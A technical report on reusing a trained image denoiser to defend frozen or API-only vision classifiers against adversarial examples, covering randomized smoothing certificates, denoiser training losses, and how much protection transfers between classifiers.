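# Reusing one trained denoiser across many frozen classifiers and API-only vision models

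## How a denoiser protects a classifier that cannot be changed

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "panda" or "traffic light", to a picture. Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, and small deliberate changes to a picture can make them mislabel it. A denoiser is a separate network that takes a noisy or attacked image and returns a cleaned image of the same size. Putting a denoiser in front of a classifier can make the classifier harder to fool without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

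A frozen classifier is one whose weights the defender does not change. Customers of a commercial vision service cannot retrain its model. The provider could, but *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) notes that a provider may not want to maintain and validate two versions of the same model. *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) adds that an owner may keep a model secret for privacy, because attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from its details. It also notes that medicine has so many trained models for different diseases that retraining them all for robustness is impractical.

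Since the denoiser is a separate part, one denoiser might serve many frozen classifiers. But engineers often train a denoiser using one particular classifier, and the result may suit that classifier better than any other. In this report, the target classifier is the one that the denoiser is meant to protect. The guide classifier is the one whose outputs help train the denoiser, and it may also be the target. A surrogate classifier is a guide with known weights that stands in for a target whose weights are hidden.

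### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by searching for the perturbation that most increased the network's error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

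*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast method for making adversarial images. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The attacker then moves every value by the same small step ε in the direction that increases it. A step of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, was enough to change the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues explained that these small changes add up. If a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m, the attacker can shift the sum by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes visibly. Stronger attacks repeat the gradient step many times, usually with projected gradient descent.

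An attacker with no limit could simply replace the picture with another one, so researchers fix a maximum size for the perturbation. They measure size in two main ways:

- The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of 4/255 means that no value may move by more than 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
- The L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation: the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. An L2 length of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8.

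L2 and L-infinity limits permit very different attacks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changes every value by 4/255 produces a perturbation of L2 length 6.1. A defense that withstands perturbations up to an L2 length of 0.5 may therefore fail against an L-infinity attack that looks tiny.

Neither limit describes real attackers well. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that a system that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) found in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that defenses often work against particular types of attack and that no single mechanism handles every threat.

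### Removing the attacker's perturbation

The denoiser D cleans an input image x, the frozen classifier f classifies the cleaned image D(x), and the system returns the label f(D(x)). The obvious purpose of D is to remove whatever the attacker added.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) built a well-known system of this kind in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They attacked 30,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in several ways to obtain 210,000 training images. They trained a denoiser so that the classifier Inception v3 would respond to the cleaned image as it did to the original. On attacks against Inception v3 with an L-infinity limit of 16/255, the denoiser raised accuracy from 14.4% to 69.2%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 76.2%. A related version took first place among 107 teams in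 a 2017 competition on defenses.

Those figures depend on what the attacker knew. Liao and colleagues called the attacks on Inception v3 "white-box" because the attacker had the classifier's weights, but they acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" was the proper term. An oblivious attack targets the classifier without knowledge of the denoiser, while an adaptive attack targets the classifier and denoiser together.

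In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran the adaptive version of the attack and reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%. They needed an L-infinity limit of only 4/255, a quarter of the larger limit in the original tests, and they could also choose which wrong label the system gave. Standard projected gradient descent was enough because the denoiser is differentiable and deterministic, so the denoiser and classifier can be attacked as a single network.

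A good result against oblivious attacks is weak evidence of security. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats an oblivious test as a sanity check and warns that an adaptive attack should almost always do substantially better; if it doesn't, the attack is most likely badly designed. Oblivious tests still have some use in studying transfer, because they can show whether a denoiser trained with one classifier removes perturbations that would have fooled another, even though a determined attacker could defeat both systems.

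Even if a defense withstands a stronger attack, a different attack may still break it. Later attacks have broken many defenses that passed the tests in their original papers. For a denoiser that removes the attacker's perturbation, failed attacks are the only evidence of robustness.

### Removing noise that the defender added

Salman and colleagues used the denoiser differently. The defender adds random noise to the image, and the denoiser removes that noise. The attacker's perturbation can take any form, but the defender chooses the noise and knows its distribution exactly, which makes it possible to prove robustness.

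The proof comes from randomized smoothing, which means classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the majority vote. Earlier researchers had proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees for it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact one for Gaussian noise. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ. Make many copies of the image, and add to every pixel value of every copy an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
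2. Classify each copy and count the labels. The most frequent label is the answer of the smoothed classifier.
3. From the counts, compute a lower bound pA on the probability that a fresh noisy copy receives the winning label, and an upper bound pB on the probability of any other label. Cohen and colleagues pick the winner from one small batch of copies, estimate pA from a separate large batch, and set pB to 1 − pA.
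4. Compute the certified radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a probability into the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability.

No perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change the smoothed classifier's answer. If pA is one half or less, the procedure abstains and certifies no radius.

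If σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the inverse normal values are 1.28 for pA and −1.28 for pB, so R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. An attacker inside that limit could change one pixel value by about 82 steps out of 255, or 100 values by about 8 steps each. The radius is larger when the classifier keeps its answer more consistently under noise. With the same σ, it would be 0.58 for a pA of 0.99 but only 0.06 for a pA of 0.6.

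The formula follows from geometry. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker's perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the winning label cannot lose many votes. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, a classifier whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift. The winner then keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the votes, where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the perturbation. In the example above, a perturbation of length 0.2 leaves the winner with at least 68% of the votes, and at 0.32 the guaranteed share falls to one half. Cohen and colleagues also showed that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone, since some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer just beyond R.

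Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change of L2 length below r alters the prediction. Correctness is required because a smoothed classifier can be stable but wrong. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 with a classifier they had trained on noisy images.

More noise permits larger certified radii but hides more of the picture. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. At σ = 1.00, the setting that did best at radius 3.0, it labelled 44% correctly and certified 12% at that radius.

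### Why smoothing alone fails on an ordinary classifier

The theorem holds for any classifier, so a defender could smooth a frozen one directly, but the result is usually poor. Noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 length of about 97 on a 224 by 224 colour image, roughly 300 times the radius in the worked example. If the classifier was trained on clean photographs, the noisy copies lie far from all its training images, and it labels them inconsistently. pA then drops, and the radius shrinks or the procedure abstains.

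Salman and colleagues smoothed an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, without a denoiser. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%, compared with 52% for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the same sharp loss for classifiers trained only on clean data, and gives it as the reason smoothing cannot directly certify off-the-shelf models.

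A frozen classifier cannot be trained on noisy images, so denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of it. The defender adds noise to copies of the image, passes each noisy copy through the denoiser, and has the classifier label the cleaned copies. The smoothed system returns the label c that maximizes the probability that f(D(x + noise)) = c, where f is the classifier, D is the denoiser, and x is the image. Salman and colleagues raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33% with a denoiser trained specifically for that classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still builds on this method, using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, as the denoiser.

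### The scope of the guarantee

The certificate applies to the denoiser and classifier together, under noise and voting. The frozen classifier alone is no safer than before, so an attacker who can send images directly to it faces no defense. The certificate also does not transfer to another classifier, because the probability pA is specific to one pair of denoiser and classifier. A defender who swaps the classifier must take a new vote.

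The theorem places no condition on how the denoiser was trained, so certificates remain as sound as before when a denoiser is reused with a new classifier. If the two are poorly matched, the cleaned copies get inconsistent labels, and the system certifies fewer inputs and smaller radii. A denoiser meant to remove the attacker's perturbation offers no such safety, because a defender can learn of a bad match only from a successful attack.

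The guarantee is statistical because the defender estimates pA from a sample. Cohen and colleagues set the error probability to 0.001, so each image had at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a radius that was too large. Greater certainty and larger radii both require more noisy copies, and they used about 100,000 per certificate.

The bound covers every perturbation shorter than R, even one computed by an attacker who knows σ and has the weights of both the denoiser and the classifier. *RRISE* (2026) contrasts certificates with defenses that rest on experiments, which remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

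The certificate does not cover perturbations larger than R. A radius of 0.32 is about a twentieth of the L2 length that an L-infinity limit of 4/255 allows, so it would not rule out the attack that Athalye and Carlini used. Cohen and colleagues also point out that, even within the radius, an attacker can push the vote close to a tie, and a system that uses a limited number of copies will then abstain. Abstaining avoids a wrong answer, but a service that often abstains may be of little use.

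### What the defender can see

Writers on this subject use the term "black-box" inconsistently. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticized earlier papers for applying the same words to different assumptions, and later papers have continued to do so. Salman and colleagues call a classifier black-box when they train the denoiser on surrogates. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the defender can only query the classifier. They object that choosing a good surrogate already requires knowing the target's model type and task. For a medical system, a defender without specialist knowledge may be unable to choose one.

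Three levels of access cover the cases that matter here.

| Access to the target | What the defender obtains | What the target can contribute to training |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights and all outputs | Exact gradients, computed through the classifier |
| Query access with probabilities | A score for each class | Gradients estimated from small changes in the scores |
| Query access with labels only | The top label | Very little, since a small change to the image usually leaves the label as it was |

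A defender at either query level can also use a surrogate. A zeroth-order gradient is an estimate computed from differences between the classifier's outputs, without backpropagation through the classifier.

The certificate holds even if an attacker has the classifier's full weights and the defender, such as a customer of the service, sees only its answers. A denoiser is harder to train without access to the classifier's internals, but certification only requires counting the labels the classifier returns, so the defender can still measure how well the finished denoiser works.

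### Measuring what a transferred denoiser keeps

A denoiser can protect a classifier less well if it was trained with a different one. The defender could often avoid this loss by training a new denoiser for the new target, but reusing the old one saves that work. Protection can also be weaker when the target is hidden from the start, because the defender cannot train with it in the ordinary way and has to use a surrogate or estimated gradients.

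Raw accuracy is a poor guide to either loss, because classifiers differ in how well they do with no denoiser and in how much the best denoiser can help them. A ratio puts the results on a common scale:

retained share of the gain = (accuracy with a transferred denoiser − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with a target-trained denoiser − accuracy with none)

"Accuracy" can mean accuracy under a given attack or certified accuracy at a given radius, as long as all three figures use the same measure. For certified accuracy, "none" means smoothing without a denoiser. A share of 100% means that the transferred denoiser does as well as one trained for the target, and 0% means that it gives no benefit. The share is negative if the transferred denoiser lowers accuracy, and it exceeds 100% if that denoiser does better than the one trained for the target.

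In the ResNet-50 experiment, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4% with no denoiser and 33% with a denoiser trained using ResNet-50 itself. When Salman and colleagues treated ResNet-50 as hidden and trained the denoiser using a smaller related model, certified accuracy was 31%. The gain over no denoiser was 93% as large as when they used ResNet-50 for training ((31 − 4)/(33 − 4)).

The ratio can mislead when the gain is small. At radius 1.5, the corresponding accuracies were 0%, 6% and 4%. The transferred denoiser again fell two percentage points short, but it retained only 67% of the gain because the full gain was only six points. The ratio can also be high when protection is weak, if the target-trained denoiser was itself weak, so the ratio should be read alongside the accuracies.

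When a commercial service keeps its weights secret, nobody outside the company can train the comparison denoiser in the usual way. Researchers therefore estimate the retained share from experiments like this one, in which they treat a classifier with known weights as if it were hidden.

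## How the training loss ties a denoiser to one classifier

Training adjusts a denoiser's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad the cleaned images are. Some losses only compare the cleaned image with the original. Others pass the cleaned image through a guide classifier and score the classifier's output, so the denoiser learns to produce images that suit that classifier. The main comparisons of these losses date from 2017 and 2020, and work from 2024 to 2026 has revised some of their conclusions.

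### Pixel error

The simplest loss compares the cleaned image with the original, pixel by pixel. Liao and colleagues trained on attacked images and added up the absolute differences:

L = ‖D(x*) − x‖₁

Here x is the clean image, x* is the attacked version and D(x*) is the denoiser's output. Salman and colleagues, whose denoiser removes random noise, used the squared error:

L = E ‖D(x + δ) − x‖₂²

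where δ is Gaussian noise and E is the average over training images and draws of noise.

Neither formula contains a classifier, and neither needs labelled images. If the training images are corrupted only with Gaussian noise, the denoiser comes out the same whichever classifier it will later protect. Training on attacked images makes the denoiser depend somewhat on a classifier, because computing an attack requires one. Liao and colleagues attacked Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet-50, singly and together, so even their pixel-trained denoiser learned from perturbations designed to fool those networks.

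### Error amplification

Liao and colleagues preferred a U-Net denoiser. This network shrinks the image to capture its overall content and then enlarges it again, with direct links that carry fine detail across. It estimates the attacker's perturbation and subtracts that estimate from the image.

The U-Net trained on pixel error removed much of the perturbation but gave little protection. On attacks of size 16/255 aimed at Inception v3, pixel error fell from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy also fell, from 14.4% to 13.8%. On attacks of size 4/255, accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. Training the same U-Net with a loss that compared Inception v3's class scores instead of pixels raised accuracy on these smaller attacks to 75.2%.

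Ranking the denoisers by pixel error even put them in the wrong order. A plainer network without the direct links produced images with about twice the pixel error of the size-4 attacks, but Inception v3 labelled 51.4% of those images correctly. The network was not a real solution, though, because it also cut accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%.

To explain the mismatch, Liao and colleagues measured how far each layer's response to an altered image departs from its response to the clean one:

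E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where x′ is the altered image and f_l is the output of layer l. They averaged this over 30 attacked images. After pixel-trained denoising the error was small at the first layers, but it grew from layer to layer. At the top, where the network chooses a label, it was close to the error from attacked images that no denoiser had cleaned. Random noise caused a much smaller error there. Liao and colleagues named this growth error amplification.

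A likely reason is that the leftover perturbation is a weaker copy of the attack. If a denoiser removes 60% of the attacker's change from every pixel, the remaining 40% still lines up with the network's weights and adds up across the image, whereas random leftovers mostly cancel. This may also be why pixel error works better as a training loss in denoised smoothing, where the noise isn't aimed at any classifier. Salman and colleagues found that pixel-trained denoisers gave much higher certified accuracy than smoothing without a denoiser.

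### Matching the guide's internal responses

Liao and colleagues dealt with error amplification by measuring the error at the top of the guide instead of at the pixels:

L = ‖f_l(D(x*)) − f_l(x)‖₁

In the feature-guided version, l is the last convolutional layer, which represents the image's content in detail. In the logit-guided version, l is the logit layer, which gives the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. Neither version needs labelled images, because the guide's response to the clean image is the training target.

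The guide's weights influence the denoiser through the gradient of the loss. Training computes how the loss would change with each pixel of the denoised image and adjusts the denoiser accordingly. With squared pixel error, this gradient is proportional to the difference between the denoised pixel and the original clean one. With a guided loss, the gradient is backpropagated through the guide, so it is strong for patterns that change the guide's response and weak for patterns that barely affect it. The denoiser may therefore leave in noise that the guide is insensitive to, even if that noise would mislead another classifier. It may also add patterns that push the guide towards the right response.

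The table gives Inception v3's accuracy with each denoiser. Inception v3 was also the guide. The attacks on Inception v4 test whether the denoiser can handle perturbations from a network that supplied no training images.

| Training loss | Clean images | Attacks on Inception v3, size 4/255 | Attacks on Inception v3, size 16/255 | Attacks on Inception v4, size 4/255 | Attacks on Inception v4, size 16/255 |
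|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel error | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Feature-guided | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit-guided | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| True label | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

Because all of these attacks were oblivious, the table shows which perturbations each denoiser learned to undo, not how secure it is.

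### Matching a label

Salman and colleagues asked for less than a full match of the guide's responses. Their stability loss only requires the guide to give the denoised image the label it gives the clean image:

L = E ℓ(F(D(x + δ)), f(x))

F returns the guide's probability for every class, and f(x) is its top label for the clean image. ℓ is the cross-entropy, which here equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability F gives that label. If the top label for the clean image is "elephant" and the guide gives "elephant" a probability of 0.5 after denoising, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11.

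The true-label loss replaces f(x) with the correct label y. The two losses differ only on images that the guide gets wrong, where the stability loss trains the denoiser to preserve the guide's mistake and the true-label loss trains it to correct the mistake. Salman and colleagues got comparable certified accuracy from the two losses on both CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, with the stability loss sometimes slightly ahead. The stability loss is also more convenient because it needs no labelled images.

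Label losses give the denoiser more freedom than logit matching does. The logit-guided loss is lowest when the guide's logits for the denoised image match those for the clean image, so overshooting them raises the loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the guide becomes more confident in the correct label, even beyond its confidence on the clean image. A denoiser can therefore lower the loss by altering a photograph of an elephant so that the guide classifies it as an elephant more confidently than it does the original.

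The true-label results in the table loosely fit this account. The true-label denoiser did best on attacks aimed at Inception v3, but it was slightly worse than the logit-guided one on clean images and on attacks from Inception v4. Liao and colleagues considered the differences among the three guided losses insignificant.

### Pixel pretraining followed by fine-tuning

Salman and colleagues also combined the two approaches by training a denoiser on squared pixel error and then fine-tuning it on the stability loss. The stability loss has no pixel term to keep the output close to the original image, so any remaining faithfulness comes from starting with the pixel-trained denoiser and fine-tuning it in small steps.

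A later variant keeps a reconstruction term throughout. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, fine-tuned pretrained denoisers on attacked images with the loss

L = L_rec + λ L_label

where L_rec is the loss from pretraining, L_label is the true-label loss through a frozen classifier, and λ is 0.1. They also added noise to each image and masked parts of it before denoising, to break up the attacker's perturbation. They tested the result with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at size 8/255. For the classifier WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 44.7% to 59.2% with one denoiser and from 59.6% to 72.9% with another. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes: the first denoiser went from 38.5% to 40.2%.

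When the second denoiser is fine-tuned, the reconstruction term compares its output with the attacked image, not the clean one, so this term does not reward removing the attack. The classifier term does, so the added protection is closely tied to the classifier that guides training.

### Certified accuracy by loss

Salman and colleagues compared the losses in the white-box setting, where the guide and the target are the same network. With a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, training from scratch on the stability loss beat both training on pixel error alone and pixel pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Their best denoiser reached a certified accuracy of 56% at radius 0.25 and 41% at radius 0.5, compared with 7% and 3% for smoothing without a denoiser. This brought the frozen classifier within a few points of a ResNet-110 trained on noisy images with Cohen and colleagues' method, which reached 59% and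 45%.

On ImageNet, pretraining on pixel error and then fine-tuning with the stability loss beat training on pixel error alone for all three targets (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50) at every noise level. At radius 0.5, the fine-tuned denoisers gave a certified accuracy of 29% for ResNet-18 and 32% for ResNet-34, compared with 1% and 2% for smoothing without a denoiser. The gap between the denoised classifiers and classifiers trained on noise was wider than on CIFAR-10 and grew with the noise level. Salman and colleagues did not train a denoiser from scratch with the stability loss on ImageNet because they judged it too computationally demanding, so this experiment leaves open whether that would have done better.

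### Training time

Salman and colleagues published the average time they needed to train each denoiser. DnCNN and MemNet are standard denoising networks.

| Denoiser and images | Hardware | Pixel error | Extra time for stability fine-tuning | Stability loss from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN, CIFAR-10 | One P100 GPU | 0.8 hours | 0.3 hours | 9.8 hours |
| MemNet, CIFAR-10 | One P100 GPU | 2.1 hours | 0.7 hours | 20.8 hours |
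| Wider DnCNN, CIFAR-10 | One P100 GPU | 3.1 hours | 0.8 hours | 26.0 hours |
| DnCNN, ImageNet | Four V100 GPUs | 8.8 hours | 36 to 42 hours | Not tried |

Training from scratch on CIFAR-10 took 600 passes through the data, compared with 90 passes of training on pixel error followed by 20 of fine-tuning. With ResNet-50 as the guide, one pass through ImageNet took a little over two hours, so 600 passes would have taken about 53 days. ImageNet is far larger and might need fewer passes, but the estimate explains the decision to settle for fine-tuning.

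Reusing a denoiser across classifiers saves the time of fine-tuning one for each. The pixel stage involves no classifier, so one run can serve as the starting point for any number of targets. Fine-tuning has to be repeated for every new guide, and it takes more than 80% of the total time on ImageNet. Each noise level also needs its own denoiser, so a defender who wants three noise levels for ResNet-50 would need about 153 hours on the four GPUs, including 127 hours of fine-tuning for that classifier alone. Newer hardware would shorten these times, but the proportions should stay roughly the same.

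### Perturbations that help the guide

Two observations suggest that a guided denoiser also does something besides removing noise more precisely. If greater precision were its only effect, it would probably suit every classifier.

Liao and colleagues plotted the perturbation that the denoiser subtracted, x* − D(x*), against the perturbation that the attacker added, x* − x, and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that, on average, the denoiser subtracted as much as the attacker had added. The pixel-trained denoiser had a slope below 1, so it removed only part of the attack. The logit-guided denoiser had a slope above 1, so it subtracted more than the attacker had added. Its points were widely scattered around the line, and its cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the attacked images. Liao and colleagues concluded that the logit-guided denoiser both reduces the attack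 and adds a "favorable perturbation" that makes the image easier to classify.

This is expected, because training through the guide uses the same gradient as an adversarial attack, but with the opposite sign. The denoiser therefore learns to make changes that lower the guide's loss.

The second observation comes from denoised pictures printed by Salman and colleagues. For a photograph of an elephant under heavy noise (σ = 1.00), the denoiser fine-tuned with ResNet-18 left strange artifacts that the pixel-trained denoiser did not, yet the fine-tuned denoiser gave better certified accuracy. The artifacts are weaker evidence than the slope because they might help ResNet-18 classify the image, or they might remain only because they don't affect its output and so training didn't remove them.

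### What this implies for reuse

The experiments suggest the hypothesis that plain noise removal should still help when a denoiser is used with another classifier, since a cleaner image is useful to any classifier. Benefits specific to the classifier that guided training may be lost, and artifacts that classifier ignored may even harm the new classifier's accuracy. Pixel-trained denoisers should then lose little with a new classifier, while guided denoisers should lose part of their advantage.

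There is good reason to expect a denoiser trained with one classifier to lose only limited effectiveness when it is used with another. Szegedy and colleagues observed that attacks transfer between networks, which implies that different networks respond to some of the same patterns, so helpful perturbations may transfer too. Liao and colleagues found that a denoiser guided by Inception v3 protected a ResNet almost as well as one guided by the ResNet itself. But when they entered the 2017 competition, they trained a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers and averaged the classifiers' scores.

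More recent work supports the first half of the hypothesis, with some reservations. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, trained a denoiser to restore clean pixels from half-masked attacked images, with no classifier in the loss. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNet, then put each in front of an ImageNet ResNet-50. Under attacks of size 4/255 that reduced the undefended ResNet-50's accuracy to 0%, accuracy was 70.6% with the CIFAR-10 copy and 73.9% with the ImageNet copy. The training set made less difference for DISCO, an earlier pixel-trained denoiser, which reached 69.1% when trained on CIFAR-10 and 70.4% when trained on ImageNet in the same test.

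Those figures also cast doubt on the idea that pixel error is a poor loss for removing attacks. The pixel-trained U-Net of 2017 had failed on ImageNet at the same attack size. The two experiments used different classifiers, attacks and denoisers, so it is hard to say why their results differ, but error amplification clearly doesn't make every pixel-trained denoiser fail. The main limitation is that Chen and Lu used only attacks computed without the denoiser. They also changed the images and the classifier together, so their test does not isolate the effect of a new classifier.

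*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a guided denoiser under adaptive attack. The denoiser hides patches of an image, predicts them from the rest, and changes the image in small steps until the prediction improves. The researchers then fine-tuned the predictor on the true-label loss, using WideResNet-28-10 as the guide and attacks computed against the whole system. This raised the stronger version's CIFAR-10 accuracy under attacks of size 8/255 from 50.6% to 62.1%.

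On a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, the fine-tuned denoiser gave 58.4%. The denoiser without fine-tuning gave 52.1% there, and a version apparently fine-tuned with WideResNet-70-16 itself gave 63.9%. As the hypothesis predicts, the fine-tuned denoiser lost some of its advantage in the move, keeping about 53% of the gain from fine-tuning ((58.4 − 52.1)/(63.9 − 52.1)).

That estimate is rough. Dou and colleagues used only 512 test images, so chance could shift each accuracy by about two points. For L2 attacks, they report both 75.5% and 69.6% for what appears to be the same test of the fine-tuned denoiser on WideResNet-70-16. Depending on which set of figures is right, either 22% or 80% of the L2 gain carried over. The two classifiers also belong to the same family, so the transfer was probably easier than it would be to an unrelated design.

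## Moving an attack-trained denoiser to another classifier

In 2017, Liao and colleagues put a denoiser guided by one classifier in front of a different one. It gave more than 90% of the protection of a denoiser trained for the new classifier. Later researchers also got good results with other denoisers and targets, but most tested only against attackers who did not account for the denoiser.

### From Inception v3 to a ResNet

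Liao and colleagues trained a logit-guided denoiser with Inception v3, placed it in front of a ResNet, and compared it with a denoiser guided by the ResNet itself. They tested both on the same 10,000 ImageNet photographs, attacked with the one-step gradient method and a four-step version of it. In one test set, the one-step attack targeted Inception v3 alone, while the four-step attack targeted Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet-50 together. In the other, both attacks targeted Inception v4.

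| Denoiser in front of the ResNet | Clean images | Attacks on Inception v3, size 4/255 | Attacks on Inception v3, size 16/255 | Attacks on Inception v4, size 4/255 | Attacks on Inception v4, size 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 63.3% | 38.4% | 67.8% | 48.6% |
| Guided by Inception v3 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 71.7% | 76.1% | 72.7% |
| Guided by the ResNet | 78.4% | 76.1% | 72.9% | 76.5% | 74.6% |
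| Retained share of the gain | | 98% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

At size 16/255, the retained share is about 97% for attacks on Inception v3, from (71.7 − 38.4)/(72.9 − 38.4), and about 93% for attacks on Inception v4, from (72.7 − 48.6)/(74.6 − 48.6). The ResNet-guided denoiser scored higher in every comparison, but by at most two points.

The reused denoiser did relatively worse on clean images, lowering the ResNet's accuracy by 1.1 points, compared with 0.1 for the denoiser trained for that network. A service that is rarely attacked might care more about the lost accuracy than about the small loss of protection.

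To test whether a denoiser could handle unfamiliar objects, Liao and colleagues also trained a new one on images from 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250, with Inception v3 as both guide and target. Under attacks made against Inception v3, accuracy rose from 15.4% to 73.9% at size 4/255 and from 15.3% to 65.7% at size 16/255. Under attacks of size 16/255 made against Inception v4, it rose from 41.7% to 72.2%. These figures are close to those for a denoiser trained on all the classes, so the denoiser had mostly learned about perturbations rather than particular objects. But Inception v3 had been trained on all 1,000 classes, so the test doesn't show how well the denoiser would work for a target with different labels.

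### Limits of the 2017 test

None of the test attacks targeted a ResNet alone. Only the four-step attacks on Inception v3 used one, and Liao and colleagues computed those on two Inception networks as well. They call the classifier in the transfer test only "Resnet", so it may not be the ResNet-50 they attacked. Many attacks did not transfer to it. Without a denoiser, it correctly classified 63.3% of the images from the smaller attacks on Inception v3, compared with 14.5% for Inception v3 itself. The retained shares therefore describe how well each denoiser protects a ResNet from perturbations computed wholly or partly on other networks. Perturbations computed on the defended ResNet alone would have been a harder test, especially for a denoiser trained without that network in its loss.

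The denoiser was also trained on ResNet attacks. Five of the seven kinds of attack in Liao and colleagues' training set used a ResNet-50, either alone or together with Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2, and they produced 150,000 of the 210,000 training images. The experiment changed the guide but kept the same training attacks, so it can't show how well a denoiser would work with a classifier design that had played no part in its training.

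Liao and colleagues' own competition entry suggests that they still saw value in separate denoisers. Their winning 2017 system used two adversarially trained Inception models (trained partly on attacked images), a ResNet-152 and a ResNeXt-101, each with its own feature-guided denoiser. Against 91 attacks designed to cause any wrong label and 65 designed to cause a particular one, it scored 0.953, while the runner-up scored 0.924. They did not report how a single shared denoiser would have scored. Because a few points decided the ranking, the small advantage of a matched denoiser could have justified the extra training.

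The most serious limit is that every attack in the transfer test was oblivious.

### The same denoiser under an adaptive attack

Athalye and Carlini removed that limit in 2018 with the adaptive attack that reduced accuracy to 0%. They ran it on the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues had released. When they chose a wrong label in advance, the attack made the classifier output that label every time. They also noted that Uesato and colleagues had independently found the defense ineffective.

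The attack was not repeated with a swapped classifier, but there is little reason to expect a different outcome. It needs gradients through the denoiser and the classifier, which are available whichever network guided the training. If accuracy under this attack is 0% with either the transferred or the target-trained denoiser, and about 0% with no denoiser, then neither denoiser provides a gain and the retained share is undefined. The figures of 97% and 93% hold only for an attacker who doesn't know about the denoiser or doesn't account for it.

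Athalye and Carlini consider security against an oblivious attacker useless in practice. They add that even an attacker without access to the weights would normally know that a defense exists. Carlini helped define the oblivious attacker in earlier work, but only to show that some defenses fail even against an extremely weak opponent. Their result does not refute the narrower finding that the denoiser guided by Inception v3 learned to remove perturbations in a way that also helps a ResNet.

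Attacks made without knowledge of the defense soon became stronger. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, compared several defenses against attacks designed to transfer between networks. A one-step attack computed on Inception v3 succeeded against Liao and colleagues' method only 2.1% of the time. The strongest attack, which used several source networks and varied the image at each step to help the perturbation transfer, succeeded 82.6% of the time. Simple JPEG compression did about as badly against it, at 83.4%.

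### Training against a guide's internal features

Naseer and colleagues designed their own denoiser for reuse. Its guide is VGG, an older image classifier, but the loss uses neither VGG's labels nor its class scores. For each training photograph, they first search for a small perturbation that pushes VGG's internal response as far as possible from its response to the original. The denoiser then cleans the perturbed image, and training reduces the loss

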